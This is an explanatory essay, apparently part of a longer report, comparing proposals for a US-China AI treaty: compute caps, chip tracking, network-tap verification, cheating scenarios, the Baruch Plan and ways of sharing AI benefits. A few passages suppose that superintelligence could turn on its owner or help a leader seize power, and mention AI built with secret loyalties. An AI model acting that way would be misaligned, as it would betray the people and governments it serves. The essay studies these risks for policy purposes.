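| What it limits | Large training runs, research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, and unmonitored chips | Runaway AI research by AI systems, and from the mid-2030s any AI better than top human experts |
| Measure | Calculations per training run, and chips per cluster | Computing power under tradable caps, and the abilities of the best systems |
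| Who takes part | The United States and China, then as many countries as possible | The United States and China, then all countries with major AI programmes or part of the chip supply chain |
| Who is in charge | A council of the United States and China, above a technical body | No global regulator: each country regulates its own companies and the others check |
| How parties find breaches | Registers, inspections, monitored chips, interviews, whistleblowers and spying | Audits of data centres, monitoring devices and published research |
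| What follows a breach | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort | If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the data centres built under it |
| When the limits end | No fixed date | 2040 in the scenario, later if AI is still unsafe |

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24, so nobody could legally train its equivalent. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of existing models must stay below 10^23.

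The draft also requires every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under good conditions they perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second, so the time they need to reach the ban is

10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years.

The MIRI draft is weak on suspected cheating. A surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole council, which at first means both the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. Scher and colleagues took the idea of these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. If an inspection is vetoed under the MIRI draft, the government that wanted it still has its own spies and Article XII, which allows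 any member with credible evidence of a violation to act against the suspected project and commits the other members not to retaliate. A dispute over one building could therefore escalate from a blocked inspection to a military strike in a few steps.

A member can leave after 12 months' notice but must first give up or disable its large clusters and its chip-making equipment. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the others may still attack the project. The limits last until the danger has passed, which Scher and colleagues suggest might require years of proven success in making AI safe.

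Plan A allows much more. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo gives it four principles: buy time, make AI research transparent, spread AI widely and keep progress reversible. Reversibility is included because countries would keep building data centres during a slowdown. If the deal collapsed after some years, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power and move faster than before. Destroying the new data centres would return everyone to roughly where they began. To make this credible, the scenario places each side's newest computers where the other can reach them.

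The proposals differ most over how to treat knowledge of training methods. Scher and colleagues would ban research into better methods, including publishing or teaching it. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, so that outsiders can spot unsafe practices and nobody can secretly build loyalties into an AI. Openness makes honest companies easier to check, but it also gives hidden projects the latest methods.

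### Counting chips and finding data centres

Inspectors would start with chips because few companies can make them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from an advisory board, reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. ASML makes all the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory they use. Inspectors at these few factories could track each new chip until it is installed in a declared data centre. But China's own chip industry is growing, and inspectors would need Chinese cooperation to track the chips made there.

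Chips sold before the agreement are harder to account for. Investigators would have to trace them through sales records, which smugglers do not keep, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They would then move the chips to licensed "whitesites" open to the other side's auditors. Rodriguez and Cox's figure of about 99 per cent is for a different quantity, the share of AI computing power that is in large data centres a country could declare.

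Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 uses 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can see the power lines, substations and waste heat. Sixteen of the chips need about 11 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary office building. For each size of cluster, the table gives Scher and colleagues' judgement of how hard it is to find, their timetable for registering it, and the time it would need to reach the ban's threshold.

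| H100s in the cluster | Finding it | Registered by | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Difficult below this size | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Challenging | Year 2 | 2 years |

The treaty text gives countries 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit, while this timetable allows two years for the smallest ones. The longer period is more believable, so for most of the first two years no government could be sure that its rival had declared every cluster.

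Chips could in principle report their own location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares this approach with physical inspections, which could begin immediately but require access to the sites. Existing chips would need new software to report their location, and an owner who wanted to hide chips could choose not to install it.

### Checking what the chips are doing

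The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model, so inspectors also need to know what is running on them. Some crude checks are already available. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than ordinary use does, so inspectors could fit slow cables that make large-scale training impractical. If inspectors still could not tell what a data centre was doing, under the MIRI draft the owner would have to switch it off.

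A finer check would let inspectors test a company's records without reading them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting devices called network taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Together with the sampling scheme in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the process would go roughly like this:

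1. The taps turn all passing data into hashes, short codes that would no longer match if anybody altered the data.
2. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later the inspectors choose records at random, and the operator has to send the original data to a sealed facility. If the data do not match the hash, the operator has changed something.
4. Computers in the facility check whether the work broke the rules, and release only the result.

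Random checks are powerful. If 1 per cent of the records contain banned work, 300 checks have a 1 − 0.99^300 = 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of those records. If the share is only 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and inspectors need about 3,000 checks to raise it to 95 per cent. But sampling cannot catch work on chips that have no tap.

Network taps still need a good deal of engineering. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya asks whether the optical signal will need amplifying after a tap splits it, and whether manufacturers can make enough taps that handle a modern data centre's traffic. He wants demonstrations and pilot projects first.

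What inspectors look for also matters. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that adding up a model's total training computation would not be enough to expose covert development. Scher and colleagues propose using such totals but also limiting which techniques developers may use. They admit that checking that nobody is training a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they thought existing systems were probably too weak for this difficulty to matter much. Now that AI agents do a crucial part of AI engineering, inspectors would probably have to monitor how companies use their models as well as how they train them.

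### People, spies and the state of the technology

Staff can reveal violations that monitoring the hardware would miss. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. That is few enough for American and Chinese officials to interview many of them, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum abroad.

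Both governments would keep using satellites, intercepted communications and spies, so each could check on the other without its permission. Under the MIRI draft, they would also receive everything the treaty's technical body learned.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, assess how ready such methods are.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
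|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spying | Undeclared sites, but few details of what they compute | Available now |
| Interviews and human inspectors | What a project is for, if people tell the truth | Fairly quick to set up |
| Security features already in chips | That a computation followed the rules, without revealing its data | Available on some leading chips |
| New features built into chips | Potentially the same on more chips | Several years, with major unsolved problems |
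| Devices outside the chip, such as network taps | What enters and leaves a data centre | Perhaps months to build, but use at scale needs more research |
| A neutral data centre for running checks | Whether records obey the rules, without exposing them | Still to be designed and built |

New chip features take a long time to introduce, partly because of mistrust. A leading chip is too complex to inspect fully without destroying it, so China could not be sure that an American chip contained no hidden functions. A simpler device attached to a cable is easier for both sides to examine, or even to build together.

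Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and include rapid progress in algorithms and military use of AI. Even after those five years, they expect only limited checks on AI-enabled weapons, because armies do not want rivals examining their drones.

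Five years may be too long to wait, since Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Alexander expects the technology for monitoring whitesites to take one or two years, though he has also recommended grants to organisations developing it. If Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate is closer to the truth, an agreement signed soon would have to rely at first on slow cables, resident inspectors and idle chips.

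### Better algorithms and small hidden clusters

A fixed limit on computing power allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve in four years what takes 81 × 10^24 FLOP today. Keeping the limit equally strict would mean lowering the threshold for clusters from 16 H100s to a fifth of one, so inspectors would have to look for single chips in people's homes. Algorithms can also improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

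This is why the MIRI draft bans research, although Scher and colleagues say they dislike doing so. The ban would be hard to check, because a new training method may need only a few people and ordinary computers.

A cheater might also spread its work over many small sites. A hundred clusters of 15 H100s would each be under the limit and together cost about $47 million. If they could train one model together with no loss of speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight days. The draft forbids linking them, and the internet is slower than the cables inside a data centre. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, decentralised training has so far reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of leading models. But Harack and colleagues assume that it will eventually work almost as well as training in one place, so inspectors would have to cover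 small data centres too.

Alexander was answering critics who fear that controlling chips would mean controlling everybody's computer. Plan A calculates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, so governments could leave those devices unregulated. But if training methods became ten times as efficient, the share would fall to 0.5 to 1 per cent, so this argument holds only if algorithms improve slowly.

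One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement had a main objection to Plan A: if researchers can still share ideas freely, somebody will probably publish an algorithm that produces superintelligence on modest hardware, and controls on large data centres will then be useless. Someone replied that this was overstated, because Plan A includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress and relies mainly on more computing power for its gains. Another commenter estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If so, limits on chips also slow the search for better algorithms, though the remaining 10 per cent could still be enough to break the agreement.

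The commenter preferred secrecy, with Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Somebody else pointed out that both governments would then learn of any dangerous algorithm, and either could run it in secret. The deal would then hold only if each government feared the technology too much to use it, even undetected.

### What inspectors would give away

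In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections must reveal enough to show whether a state is cheating, but not so much that they help its enemies attack it. Often no inspection can do both. They find this problem in the arms competition between the great powers before the Second World War, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991.

Inspections that catch more cheating can also expose more secrets, and this trade-off can prevent a deal that both countries want. As an invented example, suppose that mutual restraint is worth 30 to each country, and that each will trust an agreement only if inspections catch at least 70 per cent of cheating. Light inspections catch only 40 per cent, which is too little, and expose secrets worth 5. Thorough inspections catch 90 per cent but expose secrets worth 40, which is more than restraint is worth. If inspections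 using a neutral data centre could catch 90 per cent and expose secrets worth only 10, each country would gain 20 from signing. Harack and colleagues hope to achieve something like this with hashes and sealed facilities.

For AI, the secrets include model weights, training methods, military uses and the locations of data centres. A register of every large cluster could be used as a list of targets, and Scher and colleagues say one advantage of moving chips into fewer places is that other countries could disable them more easily. Registering and concentrating chips conflicts with Mazarr's proposal to disperse and conceal data centres.

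Nuclear arms inspectors have been able to check compliance without learning much else. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of land-based missiles, so any such missile that inspectors found would be a violation. The treaty allowed inspectors to watch the gates of certain missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh vehicles large enough to hold a missile, and X-ray some of them, but could not go inside the factory, which limited what they learned beyond missiles. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating.

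The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the violation in 1992. Inspections might not have helped much, because a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons.

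The Soviet case also shows that a large secret programme can run for years before a whistleblower exposes it. Scher and colleagues expect secret AI projects to leak because so many people would have to take part. But Biopreparat and its partners employed tens of thousands of people, and it still took 14 years for a senior insider to expose the programme.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why some technologies with both civil and military uses are easier to control than others. Control depends on how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses look alike, and close inspection exposes many unrelated secrets when the technology is widespread. Missiles are easy to recognise and have few other uses, while biotechnology is widely used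 and its military uses are hard to tell from its civil ones.

Large clusters of AI chips are fairly easy to recognise, so inspectors could count them much as they would watch a missile factory. Checking what a cluster is computing is closer to inspecting a laboratory, because the computation is invisible from outside and mixed up with the work of banks, hospitals and armies. An agreement that limited only the number of chips would therefore be much easier to check than one that also limited their use, but it would leave both countries free to use all their permitted chips for dangerous research.

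### How much cheating could an agreement survive?

A small violation is not necessarily a disaster. Training a model slightly above 10^24 FLOP on a hidden cluster would violate the MIRI draft, but the model would be no more dangerous than those companies already sell. The agreement fails if a cheater can reach superintelligence before the other parties find and stop them.

In the version of Plan A's scenario where one side cheats, the hidden project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them are used for AI research, so the hidden project has 0.5 per cent as much computing power as the open projects. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thinks a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up.

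During a pause, though, a hidden project only has to keep working while the others stand still. Suppose the open projects could get from the paused level to superintelligence in one year using all their resources. The table shows how long the hidden project would take. Research speed might be proportional to computing power, or only to its square root, in which case a hundred times the power would make research ten times faster.

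| Hidden project's methods | Speed proportional to computing power | Speed rises with its square root |
|---|---|---|
| As efficient as everyone else's | 200 years | 14 years |
| Ten times as efficient | 20 years | 4.5 years |

Plan A's pause lasts about five years, from the mid-2030s to 2040, so on these assumptions it could survive a hidden project of this size unless the project also found much better methods. A halt of several decades would fail in three of the four cases if nobody found the project. This helps explain why Scher and colleagues want to search for clusters as small as 16 chips and also stop research. But longer projects are harder to hide. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the cheater would need a secret supply of new ones. If its rivals had a 10 per cent chance of discovering the project each year, they would find a 14-year project 77 per cent of the time and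 a four-and-a-half-year project 38 per cent of the time.

A government that openly broke the agreement could move much faster. If it expelled the inspectors and took over a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about 12 days. Under the MIRI draft, a country accused of a violation has five days just to explain itself. Scher and colleagues believe that good verification and a firm will to enforce the rules would be enough, but they also mention stronger options, such as switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, or data centres in third countries that could seize them. Plan A partly follows this approach by keeping the newest data centres within the other side's reach. These measures give the injured party time to respond, but they require both governments to trust that nobody will use them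 first.

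## Why might inclusive arrangements be hard to secure?

Inclusive arrangements are hard to agree on because each additional party brings more interests to satisfy. Governments disagree about what share each should get, and some can refuse to join. Inclusive arrangements are also hard to keep safe, because each party with access to advanced AI is another place from which it can leak. Solving one problem can make the other worse. For example, a leading country might persuade a lagging one to sign by giving it access to its models, but thieves could then steal the models from either country.

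### Who would get what?

Plan A would let other companies and countries catch up with the leader, which Kokotajlo considers one of its benefits. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks this catching up could make the deal unacceptable in Washington. The United States would lose its lead if the terms brought China to the frontier, but Beijing would see terms that preserved that lead as containment. Even if both governments feared losing control of AI, they could still disagree about what each should concede.

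A large enough shared danger can overcome this disagreement. Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 to the two countries together if all goes well, and a race has a 30 per cent chance of destroying everything. Racing is then worth 70. If both expect the leader to end up with four-fifths of that, the leader expects 56 and the laggard 14. A deal that cut the risk to 10 per cent would be worth 90, so both would gain from any division that gave the leader more than 56 and the laggard more than 14.

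But the deal can become impossible if the two countries make different forecasts. A laggard that expects to catch up and win half would want at least 35. The leader still wants at least 56, so together they want at least 91, and there is only 90 to divide.

A deal can also fail because it changes the balance of power. Suppose the laggard accepts a small share, catches up during the slowdown, and then demands half. The leader gets 45, less than the 56 it expected from racing. The laggard could promise not to reopen the terms, but nothing would hold it to that promise. The same commitment problem makes laggards fear leaders.

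Forecasts differ. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a 2026 critique, puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months but lists many industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, industrial robots and electricity. If China is confident that it is rising, it may see no need for one of the most invasive agreements in history. One of Plan A's authors conceded in reply that China would have less reason to sign if it was catching up, but added that the United States would then have more, since the side that is falling behind usually wants a deal more. This would help secure a deal only if the two governments agreed on which was falling behind.

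Friedman doubts that better information would be enough. Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control to a stronger one that exposed their research, limited their armed forces and reduced the Party's power.

Plan A also leaves open how the two governments would settle disputes. In its scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique but Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critic objects that governments sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes in this way, and that any voting rule acceptable to one side would probably be unacceptable to the other.

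Plan A replies that openness combined with case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation. That may be true, but officials would have to give their main rival the power to destroy their newest data centres without knowing what might provoke an attack. The critic points out that a country whose economy depended less on AI chips could even gain by destroying both sides' data centres.

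Plan A does not predict that governments will adopt it. Rodriguez and Cox report that it gives itself, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Friedman cites a range of 3 to 15 per cent, and says Plan A estimates a 48 per cent chance that such a deal would collapse or weaken seriously within ten years.

### Holdouts, free riders and elections

Controlling AI chips requires agreement from more than two governments. Friedman lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union among those with their own interests and bargaining power. If a deal needed five governments, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of all five agreeing would be only 59 per cent. Each could also refuse to agree unless it received a large share of the gains. If the deal would create a total gain of 20 and each of the five demanded 5, the demands would total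 25 and the deal would fail.

Countries can benefit from an agreement to slow AI development without joining it. Suppose that a slowdown makes a small country safer by an amount worth 5, whether or not it takes part, and that it would lose 2 in business by joining. It gets 3 by joining and 5 by staying out. The members could change this by selling advanced chips only to one another. If losing access to chips made the country worse off by 4, staying out would be worth only 1.

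Most smaller states have nothing that the United States or China needs, so they cannot block a deal or demand much from it. Hosting data centres could give a few of them some influence. Plan A would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could reach them. Friedman objects that this treats both hosts as convenient locations rather than sovereign countries. Mongolia could ask for a lot in return, but two great powers would be watching property on its soil that either might want to destroy.

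Domestic politics could prevent a deal even if both leaders wanted one. Friedman points out that private companies own the American laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China can direct its companies more easily but is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure. He thinks Plan A gives each country the other's strengths.

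A deal also has to outlast the leaders who sign it. One meant to run from 2029 to 2040 would have to survive the US presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If each election had a 30 per cent chance of producing a president who would abandon the deal, its chance of surviving both would be 49 per cent.

Kokotajlo imagines an arrangement more like the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War than a single treaty signing. Hundreds of officials on both sides would be in constant contact and work out the details as they went. The wartime allies cooperated closely without much trust, even as Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme. But they had a common enemy, and their cooperation did not last long after its defeat.

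### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a new United Nations commission with an American offer to give up the atomic bomb. He told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study this episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* for lessons about technologies such as AI.

The offer grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a group of experts including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had completed in March. They thought inspecting national programmes would not be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and carry out all the dangerous work. Countries could still run nuclear power stations. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied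 more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

Baruch made the plan tougher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no country able to veto it in the Security Council. The process would start with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States still had to reveal very little. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only leverage was American ignorance of its atomic progress and uranium supplies, and that the plan asked it to give up both advantages first. The Americans could then have abandoned the plan, keeping the information and their bombs.

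The Soviet counterproposal had the opposite fault. It required countries to destroy all atomic bombs within three months, when only the United States had any. It also kept the veto and left each country to punish its own violators. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The United States and the Soviet Union both continued their bomb programmes throughout the talks.

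Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced more than enough obstacles to defeat it. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Many American officials saw little need for a deal because they were confident of their lead. Two government science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. One later war plan still assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

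American politics also made agreement harder. President Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted it. Baruch then publicly called abolishing the veto essential so often that he could hardly compromise on it. Yet the veto mattered little in practice, since other countries could respond to a serious violation without the Security Council's permission. A better negotiator would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required very different conditions, such as a Soviet Union willing to accept second place, or two powers equal enough to make matching concessions.

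### How far does the comparison go?

Several differences make AI harder to control than the atomic bomb was. Private companies lead its development and already sell it around the world. Dangerous AI research is harder to detect from outside than nuclear tests are. Once a country can reliably retaliate with nuclear weapons, it gains little from building more, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point where better AI stops being useful. In 1946 everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima, but governments may have to decide how to control AI without such an example.

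Other differences from 1946 also favor cooperation. Great powers now know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did then, and Zaidi and Dafoe considered their interests less directly opposed. AI is also more dangerous than nuclear weapons to the country that has it. Kokotajlo points out that a nuclear arsenal is unlikely to turn on its owner or help a president become a dictator, but he thinks superintelligence could do both. The leading country therefore has a selfish reason for restraint that the United States lacked in 1946.

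One failure cannot show that international control always fails, and Zaidi and Dafoe recommend studying how officials made decisions more than the result. Remarkably, a country with a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon officially offered to give it up. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes the episode as evidence of how strongly countries resist giving up sovereignty. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than limited rules with targeted enforcement. Later history supports that view, because governments founded the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. But partial measures took more than a decade to arrive, and by 1959 the two superpowers had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads.

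### More parties, more places to leak

If ten parties each hold a copy of the same model, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40%.

With two parties it is about 10 per cent.

The risks may not be independent. If all ten parties protect their copies with the same software, one flaw could expose every copy at once. In the extreme case, either all ten leak or none does, and the chance of a leak stays at 5 per cent. That is better than the 40 per cent chance of at least one leak if the risks were independent, since a single leak can do as much damage as ten. But thieves would work much harder to find a flaw that opened all ten copies, so each party's risk might exceed 5 per cent.

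Security also varies between parties. Suppose nine careful parties each have a 1 per cent chance of a leak and a careless tenth has a 30 per cent chance. The chance of at least one leak is 36 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if the tenth stays out. A minimum security standard could therefore reduce this risk more than a limit on the number of members.

The Manhattan Project shows that partners are only one source of leaks. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came with the British team, passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union, but so did Theodore Hall, who was American. The US government also gave away useful information. In August 1945 it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb worked, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had supported publication to justify the project's huge cost and to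 mark the limits of what officials could reveal. He also wrongly believed that the report would be of little use to the Soviets. He cut a reference to an unexpected problem in the reactors from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed the omission.

The risk of sharing advanced AI depends as much on what the parties share as on how many parties there are. A country that uses a model in someone else's data centre never holds a copy, and the owner can cut off its access, though the country may train a rival model on the answers. A country that receives the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can keep them permanently and remove the safeguards. Sharing training methods is riskier still, because they help the recipient build the next model and a researcher can remember them and take them elsewhere. The danger therefore grows with the number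 of copies. Since sharing money gives no one a copy, 150 countries could share the profits from a single well-guarded model without adding to the danger.

By this standard, Plan A takes a large risk by publishing training methods, and relies on control of the chips to stop others from using those methods. Safety techniques are often better to share. Between 1961 and 1963, the United States shared basic nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union because an accidental explosion in either country would have endangered both.

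### The cost of keeping others out

Exclusion also has security drawbacks. A very hostile laggard may take desperate risks in the race, as in the model from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, or attack before the leader can dominate it. It may also steal what it cannot get by agreement, as the Soviet Union did when it had no official part in the Manhattan Project.

A country that excludes others may also become more aggressive. While the United States had a nuclear monopoly, several of its generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum in which Moscow would accept the Baruch Plan, which had begun as an American offer to share control, or suffer atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities. Washington did not follow this advice. The public was tired of war, planners did not know where to strike, and the country had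 only 13 bombs at the end of 1947.

Would including a rival reduce the danger of leaks by removing its reason to steal? Suppose that any country with a copy of a model has a 10 per cent chance of leaking it to terrorists. If the leader shares its model with one rival, the chance of at least one leak is 19 per cent. If it refuses, the rival has a 30 per cent chance of stealing a copy and could then leak it too. The chance that terrorists get the model is

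1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.1) = 13%.

Keeping the rival out still carries less risk of a leak, so the case for sharing the model depends on making a race or a war less likely. In this example, sharing would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of an equally bad war or accident by more than about 6 percentage points. Sharing something other than the model could reduce the rival's hostility with less risk of a leak.

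### Five ways to share

Each of these designs includes outsiders in a different way.

| Design | Who controls the AI | What outsiders get | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small founding group | The founding governments | A chance to join later | The founders keep the others out |
| Benefit sharing | The developer and its government | Money, medicine or services | The payments stop |
| Joint project | Member states | Services, or membership | The host country seizes it |
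| Open global investment | A company's shareholders, under the host country's laws | Profits and some votes | The host takes over the company, or the race continues |
| Knowledge sharing | The leader | Discoveries that the leader has already tested | The laggard uses them to race |

Starting with fewer countries makes agreement easier. If each essential government independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, there is an 81 per cent chance that two will both agree, but only a 59 per cent chance that five all will. Plan A would begin with the United States and China and add others later, but Kokotajlo now prefers that the United States start alone, regulating its own companies and then inviting China to match the rules. He believes Chinese developers depend heavily on American advances, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is wrong, the United States would lose some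 of its lead.

Countries outside the founding group may resent being left out. In late 1945 the US secretary of state offended Britain and especially France by negotiating about atomic control directly with the Soviet Union. A more serious worry, raised by a commenter on the critique of Plan A, is that for any plan that spreads power widely, there is a similar plan that leaves power with the governments carrying it out, and those governments will prefer the latter. Founders could reduce this danger by publishing the conditions for membership before they sign and giving any country that meets them the right to join. But they could still change the rules later, and most smaller states could not stop them.

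Benefit sharing gives everyone part of the proceeds from advanced AI without changing who controls it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that fairness requires it. In their example, a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the risk from superintelligence, so she should also share the gains. Sharing could also be cheap for a very rich world. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5 per cent of output would give everyone $40,000 a year.

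Bostrom and colleagues also compare benefit sharing to insurance. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, so most countries would gain from a promise that the winner will share. But a winner with a decisive advantage could break that promise, and $40,000 each would not protect a country from conquest. Benefit sharing is most useful to smaller states with no chance of winning the race. It is less likely to satisfy China, which wants security and influence as well as income.

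A joint project would give its members a say in what the AI does. Two possible models are CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Intelsat, which countries created in 1964 to run communications satellites. CERN gives each member state one vote and publishes its results. Intelsat allocated votes by investment, which at first gave the United States more than half. An AI project would probably have to be closer to Intelsat, because publishing everything would spread dangerous methods and the leading country would be unlikely to accept one vote among many. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat for decades and set up a rival system, so a project under American control might attract allies but not China.

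A single project would make violations easier to recognise, since any similar work elsewhere would be forbidden. It would also concentrate power, and the host country could seize the project if relations broke down. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed spreading reactors and laboratories among several countries, so that none would gain too much if the authority collapsed. Doing the same for AI would put copies of the model in several countries, creating more places from which it could be stolen. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a body combining governments and companies, but lists the centralisation of power and private-sector resistance among its challenges.

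An investment market could include outsiders without a new international body. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies build AGI and that people and governments worldwide, including rivals, be able to buy shares in them. In his example, each foreign country could own up to perhaps 20 per cent of an American company. The US government could still block unsafe products but would promise not to nationalise the company. Powerful shareholders at home and abroad would then have a personal interest in protecting the company's property rights. Some data centres could be in other countries, which could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promise.

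Bostrom argues that global share ownership would be more equal than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. Even if every American had an equal stake in a national project, its worldwide Gini coefficient would be about 0.96, because the other 96 per cent of humanity would have nothing. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. The gap is small, and the comparison assumes that the American project would share nothing with foreigners. People in poor countries would have very little influence under either system, although their governments or charities could buy shares for them.

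Shares in the profits do not guarantee control. Bostrom suggests that some shares might carry 1,000 votes and others only one. If the founders held all the 1,000-vote shares, they would have 91 per cent of the votes with only 1 per cent of the shares. Foreign investors could become rich without being able to stop a dangerous decision, so a rival government might buy shares and keep racing. Bostrom presents the model tentatively, as an option to compare with others. Its main advantage is that something like it already exists, because foreigners can buy shares in many AI companies.

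The last design is the bargain from *The IAEA Solution*, in which a laggard receives knowledge in return for giving up a dangerous technology. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was a similar bargain, offering help with civilian nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Alliances also helped keep the number low, and some researchers think that civilian help spread weapons technology.

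Paying the laggard to stop racing is hard because either side can break the deal. If the leader pays every year, it will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard can no longer catch up. If it pays everything at the beginning, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Sharing knowledge avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks the deal.

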